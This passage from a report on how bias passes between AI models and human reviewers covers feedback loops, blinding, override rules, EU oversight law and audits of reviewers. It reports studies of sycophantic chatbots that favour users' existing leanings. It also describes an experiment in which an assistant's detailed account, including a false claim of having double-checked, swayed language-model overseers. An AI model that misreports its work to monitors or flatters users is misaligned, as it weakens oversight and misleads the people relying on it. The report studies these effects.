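They also worked out how much an ideal classifier, one that makes as few errors as possible, would exaggerate. If the evidence for each of two labels follows a bell curve, then

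share given the commoner label = 1 − (1 − p) × Φ(c + D/2) − p × Φ(c − D/2)

where c = −ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ D. Here p is the commoner label's true share, D is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and Φ is the same normal probability as in Khan's lending example. The table shows the results when p is 53%.

| Distance between the curves (D) | Classifier's accuracy | Share given the commoner label |
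|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 53% |
| 1 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 89% |

The classifier defaults to the more common label more often when the evidence is weaker. Reducing this part of the bias makes the classifier less accurate.

The formula probably doesn't explain the whole jump to 65% in the face experiment. The network predicted participants' answers correctly 69% of the time, and an ideal classifier with that accuracy would answer "more sad" only about 55% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the faces may not fit the bell curves, but it suggests imperfect learning added to the bias. Leino and colleagues found one way this can happen. When data are scarce, the usual training method gives too much weight to weak clues. If most of those clues point to one label, the model overuses that label even when the labels are evenly split. Developers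 can reduce this part of the bias without losing accuracy. Leino and colleagues removed such clues from a model that judged whether faces were "attractive", which eliminated 95% of its bias.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification occurs mainly when group membership is easier to recognise than the thing the model is supposed to predict. The study used a simple, artificial image task, but the same condition seems to hold in hiring, because gender is often much easier to tell from a CV than future performance.

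Overseers' judgements are noisy too: Ali and colleagues' raters often disagreed with each other. But a reward model doesn't have to exaggerate a bias in noisy ratings, because it can learn how slight the raters' preference is instead of always picking the more likely answer. Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores can still exaggerate the bias later.

### Learning from biased and accurate advice

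In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They did 30 trials with each of three algorithms: an accurate one, one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, and one with equally large errors in random directions. As with the faces, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

The biased algorithm raised participants' estimates by about two points, while the randomly wrong one produced no clear bias. When another 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials, the shift averaged five points and grew as they continued. The accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by more in a longer version of the experiment. A model can therefore improve people's judgement as well as worsen it, and reducing a model's bias might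 make its users less biased too.

Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large. A reviewer's claim that a biased model hasn't influenced them is therefore weak evidence.

### Do stereotypes grow too?

Judging dots involves no prejudice, so Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype with the image generator Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, men of any race make up 44% of financial managers.

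Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated photographs and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

This is closer to amplification, because participants already chose the white man about twice as often as would be expected by chance, and the photographs strengthened that tendency. But the researchers measured the change right after showing the photographs, and did not train a new model on participants' choices.

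*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Participants looked at 24 faces of young white adults and chose two of six words to describe each person's character. Two of the six words were stereotypically male, two stereotypically female and two neutral. Participants then judged 24 new faces while a supposed AI highlighted two of the words for each face.

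Without advice, participants favoured words that fitted gender stereotypes. Advice that matched the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and advice that contradicted them reversed it. The first experiment had 203 participants, and a repeat with 191 produced the same results. In later experiments, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of each person instead, and the stereotyping again grew or reversed according to the advice. This is good evidence that a biased model can amplify a prejudice people already have, at least in snap judgements about strangers.

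Allan and colleagues also conclude that advice spreads more effectively when it fits a stereotype. When the advice was stereotypical, participants' final lean was 37% as strong as the lean in the advice. When it was counter-stereotypical, their lean in that direction was only 21% as strong. In the repeat, the figures were 46% and 29%.

However, these percentages don't account for the lean participants had at the start. Suppose the advice has a lean of 100 in either direction, and participants working alone have a stereotypical lean of 8. If both kinds of advice move participants by 29, they end up at 37 in the stereotypical direction or 21 in the other, as in the first experiment. The difference could come entirely from their starting point, so it doesn't show that they discounted advice that challenged their stereotypes.

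### What would happen over many rounds?

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biases compound from one generation of models to the next because people's biased decisions become training data, but it does not test this. Glickman and Sharot did not test this either, since they did not train a second network on the answers of the people who had worked with the first.

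Their results can still suggest what continued growth would require. The network multiplied the first group's lean by about five, and the next group picked up about 40% of the network's lean, so a full round doubled it (5 × 0.4 = 2). If the training labels had been accurate, the network would have reproduced the lean without exaggerating it, and a full round would have cut it to 40% of its original size. The lean would also have shrunk if people had picked up less than a fifth of the network's lean.

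Reviewers vary widely in how much they follow AI advice. Wilson's participants copied most of a biased model's racial preference, while the professionals in the JRC experiment barely followed their AI. So a feedback loop could grow quickly in one workplace and die out in another, even with the same model. Practice can also reduce bias. In the first face-judging group, "more sad" answers fell from 57% in the first block to 52% in the later ones without any AI or outside correction.

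*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied a loop without people, repeatedly retraining image classifiers on data that earlier versions had partly labelled. Bias grew less when the classifier was better calibrated, meaning that the labels it rated 70% likely were correct about 70% of the time. In some runs where models supplied half of the new labels, the bias shrank, possibly because calibration improved as the dataset grew.

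The evidence on feedback loops that include people comes mostly from simulations and concerns opinions rather than prejudice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a population could become confident in a false belief if people trust AI too much and AI learns from them. It also found that the range of ideas in real chat logs narrowed around the release of new model versions, which partly supports the theory. But including people may also make a system more stable. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that networks combining people and AI ended up less polarised.

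The face experiment also differs a lot from most real oversight. Its participants were paid volunteers who saw each array for half a second, and nobody had to justify an answer or face its consequences. Recruiters and judges have more time and more evidence, so they may pick up less of a model's bias. But they may also use the same model for years instead of 300 trials, which gives them longer to absorb it.

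It is also uncertain how long such a bias lasts. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their earlier simulated diagnosis task with 175 students. Students who were not warned about the AI's errors made mistakes on 29% of the samples it always got wrong while they had its advice, and on 19% soon after the advice was removed. Unlike participants in the earlier study, they did not clearly extend the AI's bias to new, ambiguous samples.

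### Does a second opinion return the reviewer's own prejudice?

A reviewer can also create a smaller loop by asking a chat assistant about a decision they are already leaning toward. Training tends to make these assistants agreeable, so the reviewer may hear their own view repeated and mistake it for independent support.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically how this could mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose 100 recruiters each think there is a 60% chance that people with career breaks make worse employees. Sixty tell an assistant that this is true, and 40 tell it that this is false. If the assistant gives each recruiter only examples that fit what they said, and they take these as a fair sample, each will become almost certain that they were right. The recruiters are now more confident, but their average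 belief is still 60%, so as a group they are no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses simulated conversations to make a similar point.

Batista and Griffiths tested their theory by asking 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants told a chatbot their guess and received another sequence that fitted the rule. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. Of those who used an ordinary chatbot, 6% found the rule, compared with 30% of those who received random even numbers. After three rounds, confidence had risen by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and fallen by 57 points with the random numbers.

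The experiment shows that agreeable examples are worse than random ones, but every participant received some kind of example, so it doesn't show whether agreeable examples are worse than no help.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include decisions made without help, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions with a chatbot for up to four minutes and made the others alone.

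The ordinary chatbot clearly tended to agree with users, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations without the chatbot, and using it reduced that gap by about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% expected the gap to widen.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more agreeable by instructing it to build up users' confidence in their leanings, 77% of the considerations it raised supported those leanings, and the benefit disappeared. But even this version did not clearly push people further apart than deciding alone did.

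The two experiments are compatible because the chatbots gave people different information. In the number puzzle, the examples often fitted the user's guess, so they gave little reason to doubt it. In the decision experiment, more than a third of the considerations went against the user's leaning, and people's choices converged more when the chatbot raised more opposing considerations or stated more facts. Users may also have expected some flattery and allowed for it. The choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of people who used it less.

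Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Each favoured the user's side on average, though about three quarters did so less than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. They found no rise in this tendency since 2024, which counts against the idea that every bias grows with each generation of models.

Studies that found more harm often compared different kinds of chatbot. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* tested conversations about four political topics and found that agreeable chatbots could make people's views more extreme. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in that study had no such effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a real quarrel with an agreeable chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship afterwards than people who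 used a less agreeable one. This comparison shows that agreeableness matters, but it doesn't show whether people would have done better without a chatbot.

Most of these experiments involved a single short conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for three weeks as they discussed personal dilemmas with an agreeable chatbot. The conversations consistently made them feel good but did not make them more intellectually humble. This gives little reason to expect that users gradually learn to question themselves, although the study was about close relationships rather than prejudice.

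If Conlon and Schwardmann's result applied to hiring, an ordinary assistant would slightly reduce a recruiter's bias. Suppose a recruiter is initially inclined to reject 50% of women and 30% of equally qualified men. Working alone, the recruiter rejects 90% of the people they were inclined to reject and 10% of the others, so they reject 50% of women and 34% of men, a gap of 16 points. An assistant that weakened the effect of these inclinations by a fifth would reduce the gap to about 13 points. This assumes the assistant argues equally well for male and female candidates, which was not tested in any of the 30 decisions.

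## Which changes to the review process keep a reviewer's bias out?

No single change reliably keeps a reviewer's bias out. Hiding a person's group from reviewers prevents open discrimination, but in some trials it made no difference or left minority candidates worse off. Most other changes alter how closely reviewers follow the model, so they tend to reduce either the reviewer's bias or the model's by letting in more of the other.

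### Hiding the person's group

Reviewers who don't know someone's race or gender can't directly hold it against them. Jobindex masks its candidates' profiles for this reason. Similarly, a 2022 California law requires prosecutors to make an initial decision on whether to charge someone by reading a police report without names, skin colour or mentions of race.

In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they built that uses a language model to remove this information. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on real reports, it missed something the law covers in only 3.3% of them.

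But clues to race remain even when the removal works perfectly. The researchers had a language model rate the clues in 1,445 reports, then measured how well those clues predicted the arrested person's race. The table shows how often the predictions would correctly identify the non-white person's report when it is paired with a white person's report from the same county. Guessing would be right half the time.

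| Information available | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| The full report | 82% |
| What remains after the removals the law requires | 70% |
| What remains after bc2 also removes locations, hairstyles and eye colour | 63% |
| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 53% |

Experienced prosecutors might guess better or worse than this. It is also unclear whether hiding race makes their decisions fairer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024), in *Blind Justice*, registered a randomised trial to test this and measure how much extra time the procedure takes. Walia and colleagues write that a trial of race-blind charging has ended but give no results.

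Results from child protection are discouraging. Some US agencies hide a family's race from the staff who decide whether to remove a child. *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare* (Baron, Goldstein and Ryan, 2023) found no evidence that this changed the racial gap in removal decisions, which was already small, but removals took substantially longer. The UCLA Pritzker Center's *Beyond Blind Removal* found that in two Los Angeles offices that tried it, Black children were still over-represented among those removed. Hiding race at the last step can't undo a gap that arose earlier, when people decided which families to report or investigate.

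In a trial covering 598 vacancies and 1,268 candidates, France's public employment service randomly sent firms either anonymous or named résumés, according to J-PAL's *Discrimination à l'embauche et CV Anomymes, en France*. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous*, found that firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous. Firms had volunteered for the trial, so those inclined to discriminate may have stayed out. Recruiters also seem to have made allowances for weak points in a résumé, perhaps a spell of unemployment, when they could see that the candidate belonged to a minority, and anonymity prevented them from doing so.

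The same could happen with criminal charges. *Justice without Sight?* cites the law professor Hannah Shaffer, who argues that some prosecutors consciously use their discretion to reduce racial disparities. Walia and colleagues warn that where most defendants belong to a disadvantaged group, prosecutors may assume that every defendant does and treat them all more harshly.

Hiding the group from the model is a separate choice with its own risks. Gillis and colleagues showed that it can leave a reviewer's mistaken beliefs uncorrected. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) tested a screening algorithm designed to select some applicants whose quality was uncertain. Black and Hispanic people made up 24% of its selections when it could use race, ethnicity and gender and 14% when it could not, compared with 10% under the existing human process.

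### Judging before seeing the advice

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation is a remedy for automation bias. People who see a recommendation first may treat it as a starting point and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In Catalonia, officials see a rating of a prisoner's risk of reoffending from a tool called RisCanvi, then confirm or change it. They disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time, according to research cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

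Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments modelled on this system, in which participants judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. Wrong AI assessments made their judgements less accurate, especially when participants saw them before judging. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a similar result among trainee teachers. Trainees who judged first did better mainly when the AI was wrong, while those who saw misleading advice first did worse than a group with no AI.

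When the AI's advice is good, judging a case before seeing it may make reviewers less accurate. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 82% when they judged the case before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

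Having reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's recommendation does little about their own prejudice and could even protect it. A recruiter who has already rejected a woman on a hunch has a reason to defend that decision when a fair model recommends her. The recorded judgements do show how reviewers decide without the model, which many studies don't measure.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) keeps the two judgements apart for longer. The AI and a person assess each case independently, and a human approves the final choice without the AI influencing human judgement. This was more accurate than using the AI as an adviser, but it doesn't remove a prejudice that the people involved share.

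### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

A recommendation can change how much evidence a reviewer demands without changing how well they judge. Suppose a benefits officer checks 100 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones.

| Officer's threshold | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 16 | 67% |
| Low | 84 | 50 | 67% |

The officer is equally good at telling fraud from honesty in both rows. This ability is called sensitivity. The threshold, or criterion, is how much evidence the officer needs before flagging a claim. Signal detection theory calculates the two separately:

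sensitivity = Z(share of fraudulent claims flagged) − Z(share of honest claims flagged)

threshold = −½ × [Z(share of fraudulent claims flagged) + Z(share of honest claims flagged)]

Here Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is about 1 in both rows, while the threshold falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

A prejudiced officer might use the high threshold for one group and the low one for another. Their decisions would be 67% correct for both groups, but they would falsely accuse 16% of honest people in the first group and 50% in the second. A manager who checked only accuracy would miss this difference.

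In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested how AI advice affects the threshold. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

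Overall accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. But participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their threshold was 0.19 lower than without AI when they saw only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. With evidence alone, the threshold was 0.09 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who knew more about the task performed better, but their knowledge did not predict their threshold.

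The study is good evidence that recommendations can shift people's threshold while their overall performance stays the same. It is weaker evidence that showing only the evidence is better than a plain recommendation, because the published margins of error suggest the difference between those two groups could be chance. Participants without AI were also reluctant to say a theme was present, so a lower threshold was not necessarily a worse one. Since the task was a word puzzle, the experiment can't show whether recommendations move the threshold further for one group of people than for another.

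Showing evidence also lengthens each decision, to about 49 seconds compared with 29 seconds for participants who saw only a recommendation. Removing a fair recommendation also takes away something that might have corrected a prejudiced reviewer. Advice phrased as a description, as in the crisis-line experiment, may have the same drawback because people are less likely to follow it.

A compromise is to withhold only the predictions likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic, 2025) found that this partly protected clinicians from bad advice. But when clinicians learned that the AI was withholding a prediction, they missed more conditions and undertreated patients. If a model withholds predictions more often for a minority group, perhaps because it learned from fewer such patients, that group would bear more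 of these errors.

### Requiring reasons for overrides

Requiring reviewers to write down a reason for overriding advice may deter them from doing so on a hunch, and it leaves a record for others to check. Axios' *A program to mask suspects' race for better charging decisions* (2019) describes a similar rule in an early version of race-blind charging. San Francisco prosecutors made an initial decision from a report edited to mask the suspect's race, then read the full report. They could change their decision, but the system recorded the change for later analysis.

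In Yolo County, the program also asked prosecutors to explain any change to their decisions. The county's district attorney said in Route Fifty's *County DA pilots race-blind charging algorithm* (2021) that there was no sign of prosecutors changing their decisions after learning a person's race. He gave no figures, and the pilot did not compare prosecutors who had to explain changes with prosecutors who didn't, so it can't show whether biased changes would have been made without the rule.

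Yolo's prosecutors had to justify departing from their own earlier decision. A reviewer who must justify departing from a model has an incentive to agree with the model, because agreeing is less work. That could discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, although reviewers facing such a barrier don't always defer. In Allegheny County, child-welfare staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss certain calls, and they still dismissed about a third of them. Asking reviewers to explain some of their agreements too would make the burden more even.

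A written reason reveals little about a prejudice that affects what the reviewer notices, as when a judge sees remorse more readily in white defendants.

### Limiting when reviewers can override

A stricter rule allows overrides only on certain grounds, such as an error in the records, or caps their number. Suppose a firm lets recruiters override at most 5% of a model's recommendations in each group. Even if they used every override to reject a woman or accept a man, they could widen the gap in selection rates by no more than ten percentage points. The limit would also prevent them from correcting more than ten points of the model's bias.

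In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict American pupils' maths test scores from short profiles. Participants chose between an estimate from an algorithm and one from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate they chose unchanged, while others could adjust it freely.

| | No changes allowed | Changes allowed |
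|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm | 66% | 73% |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to adjust the algorithm's estimates made people more willing to use it but made their predictions slightly less accurate. They adjusted 63% of the estimates. They were a little less likely to adjust those with large errors (60%, compared with 64% of the others), and when they did, they changed them by less. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on the Oxford Business Law Blog, concludes that the human monitors failed as an emergency brake.

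That is a little harsh on the participants, who saw the same information as the algorithm. The largest errors were probably for pupils whose scores didn't fit their profiles, and nobody could have spotted those errors. The loss of accuracy was also small. The profiles listed each pupil's race, but the main results concern accuracy and don't show whether the adjustments were prejudiced.

Sele and Chugunova cite an earlier study in which people became more willing to use an algorithm when they could make even small corrections. A tight limit on the size of corrections might therefore preserve most of that willingness while restricting the damage a biased reviewer can do. The permitted grounds for an override matter too. A rule that allowed overrides only for errors in the records would have let Allegheny County's staff correct the faulty scores, but it would stop a judge from considering anything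 not in the records.

### Using several reviewers

Adding reviewers reduces bias only if they don't share a prejudice. Suppose three recruiters each reject 20% of qualified men and 30% of qualified women, and their errors are otherwise independent. A majority vote would reject about 10% of the men and 22% of the women. Both groups do better, but the gap grows from 10 points to 11. If one recruiter instead favoured men, another favoured women equally strongly and the third favoured neither, the vote would leave no gap.

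*Racial Discrimination in Child Protection* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) gives one reason to think that reviewers' backgrounds matter. The study covers nearly 220,000 child-maltreatment investigations, which agencies had assigned to investigators almost at random. Among children with the same risk of future maltreatment, Black children were 1.7 percentage points, or 50%, more likely than white children to enter foster care, and white investigators accounted for the whole gap.

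This does not test mixed teams, and a person's background does not reliably predict their prejudices. Black and white raters, for example, did not clearly differ in how offensive they found African American English. Choosing reviewers whose past decisions lean in different directions may work better than choosing them by background.

Medical screening offers evidence on how well a second reviewer corrects a wrong first opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs,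 adds that people can correct an AI's errors only when they don't make the same errors themselves.

Daish and colleagues cite evidence that groups can reduce social bias, but also that members may give up a good judgement to reach agreement. Recording each reviewer's decision before they discuss a case would preserve any disagreement.

### Can another model replace the reviewer?

A model can review far more cases than a person, but it also has biases. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers of an AI assistant. In each of 19 tasks, the assistant recommended a restaurant that was supposed to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. The overseer saw customer reviews and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews revealed the problem.

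The researchers changed only the labels on the reviews and the assistant's account of its work, called a procedural trace, which need not match how a model reached its answer. The trace ranged from nothing to a detailed walkthrough in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked a requirement, even when the restaurant did not meet it.

| Assistant's account | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
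|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The detailed accounts led the overseers to reject more good work, not to miss errors. They lowered the threshold for rejection, while sensitivity stayed about the same. The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, and was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically clear.

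The overseers often complained that they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant was an easy fix for part of the problem. When the assistant claimed to have double-checked, the labels cut Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong rejections from 96% to 65%. But the errors in this experiment were easy to find, so a persuasive account might still lead overseers to miss a subtler one.

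The same shift could create a gap between groups if the overseer were judging people instead of restaurants. If a hiring model wrote longer justifications for applicants with unusual careers, an overseer like Qwen3-Next might reject more of them, even when they were as qualified as other applicants. This needs to be tested directly.

Chen and colleagues also list biases that other researchers have found in AI judges, including preferences for longer answers, for answers in a certain position, and for their own writing. In hiring, a model's preference for its own writing could favour applicants who used the same model to write their résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes a way to check for this. The model chooses between a résumé it wrote and a human-written one for the same candidate, while people who don't know which is which judge the quality of both.

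Hiding the applicant's group may not help much with an AI reviewer either. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs changed the ratio between groups relatively little. Race and gender were still quite predictable from what remained.

Replacing a human reviewer with a model removes that person's prejudice, and it can help when the model is fairer, as the commercial tool was in Avery, Ip and colleagues' study of recruiters. But a second model may miss the same things as the first. Because of this risk, Walia and colleagues used a sample of human labels to correct the results when they had one language model check another's redactions.

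### Deference or discretion?

Pressing reviewers to defer limits their prejudice but lets the model's bias through, while encouraging them to override does the reverse. If reviewers give the model's advice the same weight for every group, a simple formula describes the trade-off:

final gap = (1 − weight) × reviewer's gap + weight × model's gap

| Weight on the model's advice | Reviewer's gap 10 points, model's gap 2 | Reviewer's gap 2 points, model's gap 10 |
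|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 80% | 3.6 points | 8.4 points |

Limiting overrides gives the model more weight in the final decision, and requiring reasons for overrides probably does too. Having reviewers judge a case before they see the model's recommendation, or showing them evidence without a recommendation, tends to give the model less weight. Whether more or less weight is better depends on whether the reviewer or the model produces the larger gap between groups, so a rule that makes hiring fairer at one firm could make it less fair at another that uses a different model. If the reviewer and the model are biased in the same direction, changing the weight can't bring the final gap below the smaller of their two gaps.

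Hiding the person's group and choosing reviewers with different leanings can avoid this trade-off because both are meant to reduce the reviewer's gap itself. An employer could combine them with limits on overrides. For example, two recruiters could judge masked applications separately, then be allowed to override the model only by stating a fact it did not have.

The formula fails for a recruiter who accepts the model's rejections of women but overrides its rejections of men. Giving that recruiter more discretion would make matters worse. So would a rule that made only the rejection of recommended candidates hard to justify, because the recruiter could still freely accept men the model had rejected. Any limit on overrides has to cover both rejecting candidates the model recommends and accepting candidates it rejects.

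## How can overseers be audited as well as models?

An organisation can audit its reviewers and raters by comparing how they judge similar cases from different groups, and by inserting test cases that differ only in the person's group. EU law requires human oversight of many AI systems, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to check the overseers for prejudice. Public examples of such audits are hard to find.

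### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It normally applies when a lender's model rejects applicants automatically, but it may not apply if a loan officer makes the final decision.

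This gives lenders a reason to have someone approve whatever the model recommends, and European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent that. Their Article 29 Working Party issued guidance that treats oversight as a "token gesture" unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025, *Better together*). In a case about airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice added that governments must give reviewers clear rules to help them respect privacy and avoid discrimination.

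Apart from that ruling, these standards mostly concern whether reviewers have real influence rather than whether they use it fairly. Some guidance treats constant agreement with a model as a sign that the decision is really automated, a test that a recruiter who often overrides a model to reject women would pass. The rules may change, since a proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process in July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

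Article 14 of the AI Act sets more detailed requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border officials.

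These duties do not apply yet. According to an annotated online copy of *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, lending and criminal justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

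Article 14 mentions over-reliance on AI but not the overseer's own prejudice. Its general aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and Corrêa and colleagues reasonably argue that this includes preventing discrimination. However, Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. Psychologists mostly see it as a problem of attention, unlike racial or gender bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found nothing in the Act's drafting history to explain the choice. They suggest lawmakers may have been willing to tolerate human error as long as people keep control.

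Focusing only on over-reliance could make prejudice worse. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers may respond by encouraging overseers to correct the system too much, which would give a prejudiced overseer more influence. The supplier knows little about the people who will use its system. Employers choose the overseers. Article 26 requires them to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a recruiter who prefers men could meet all three conditions.

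### Testing oversight before relying on it

Many governments assume that having a person oversee an algorithm makes it safer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world and finds three approaches to human oversight.

| Approach | Policies | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
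| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token reviewer may be enough to avoid the restriction |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms for the worse, sometimes in biased ways |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the policies defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients, such as explanations, often don't help |

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight make flawed algorithms look safe. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score, but a score that has no effect on sentences can't improve them.

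Human oversight can also move the blame from managers to front-line staff. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest a Black man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. He had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants institutions to justify their use of an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide experimental evidence that people can oversee it. The experiments would test members of the public first, then the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

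Green is probably too pessimistic about overseers. He writes that the vast majority of research shows people can't oversee algorithms reliably, but the recruiters at Jobindex and the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County did correct some of their models' faults. He also relies on the 2019 version of Albright's Kentucky study, whose evidence of bias by individual judges weakened in later versions. But if oversight helps in some places and does harm in others, an agency still needs to test it to find out which to expect.

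An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine made a similar proposal while the AI Act was still a draft. It called for randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use, and for not deploying a system if oversight couldn't prevent its biases. Article 14 of the Act contains no such requirement.

A trial before launch can't show how particular reviewers will behave years later, so Green also wants agencies to keep checking overrides for racial disparities. After their experiment with recruiters and bankers, Gaudeul and colleagues suggested checking overrides for bias, monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and giving reviewers clearer rules on when to override. Participants had asked for such rules and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well.

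### An audit of reviewers, step by step

An employer that wants to audit recruiters who review a model's recommendations first needs a log of what the model recommended, what the recruiter decided and why. The log should also record the model's version and what the recruiter could see. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a record of many decisions might establish bias, though a single decision can't. The AI Act's logging rules are mainly about tracing how the system works, so a log that meets them may leave out the recruiter's reasons.

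The auditor then compares override rates for men and women. The comparison has to cover both the candidates the model recommended and those it rejected, because a recruiter can favour men in either group. It also has to be between similar cases. The table shows how one recruiter treats 400 candidates whom the model recommended.

| Candidates | Men rejected | Women rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 of 160 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
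| Borderline | 10 of 40 (25%) | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| All | 18 of 200 (9%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |

The recruiter rejects almost twice as many women as men overall, but treats equally strong men and women alike. The difference arises because more of the women are borderline candidates.

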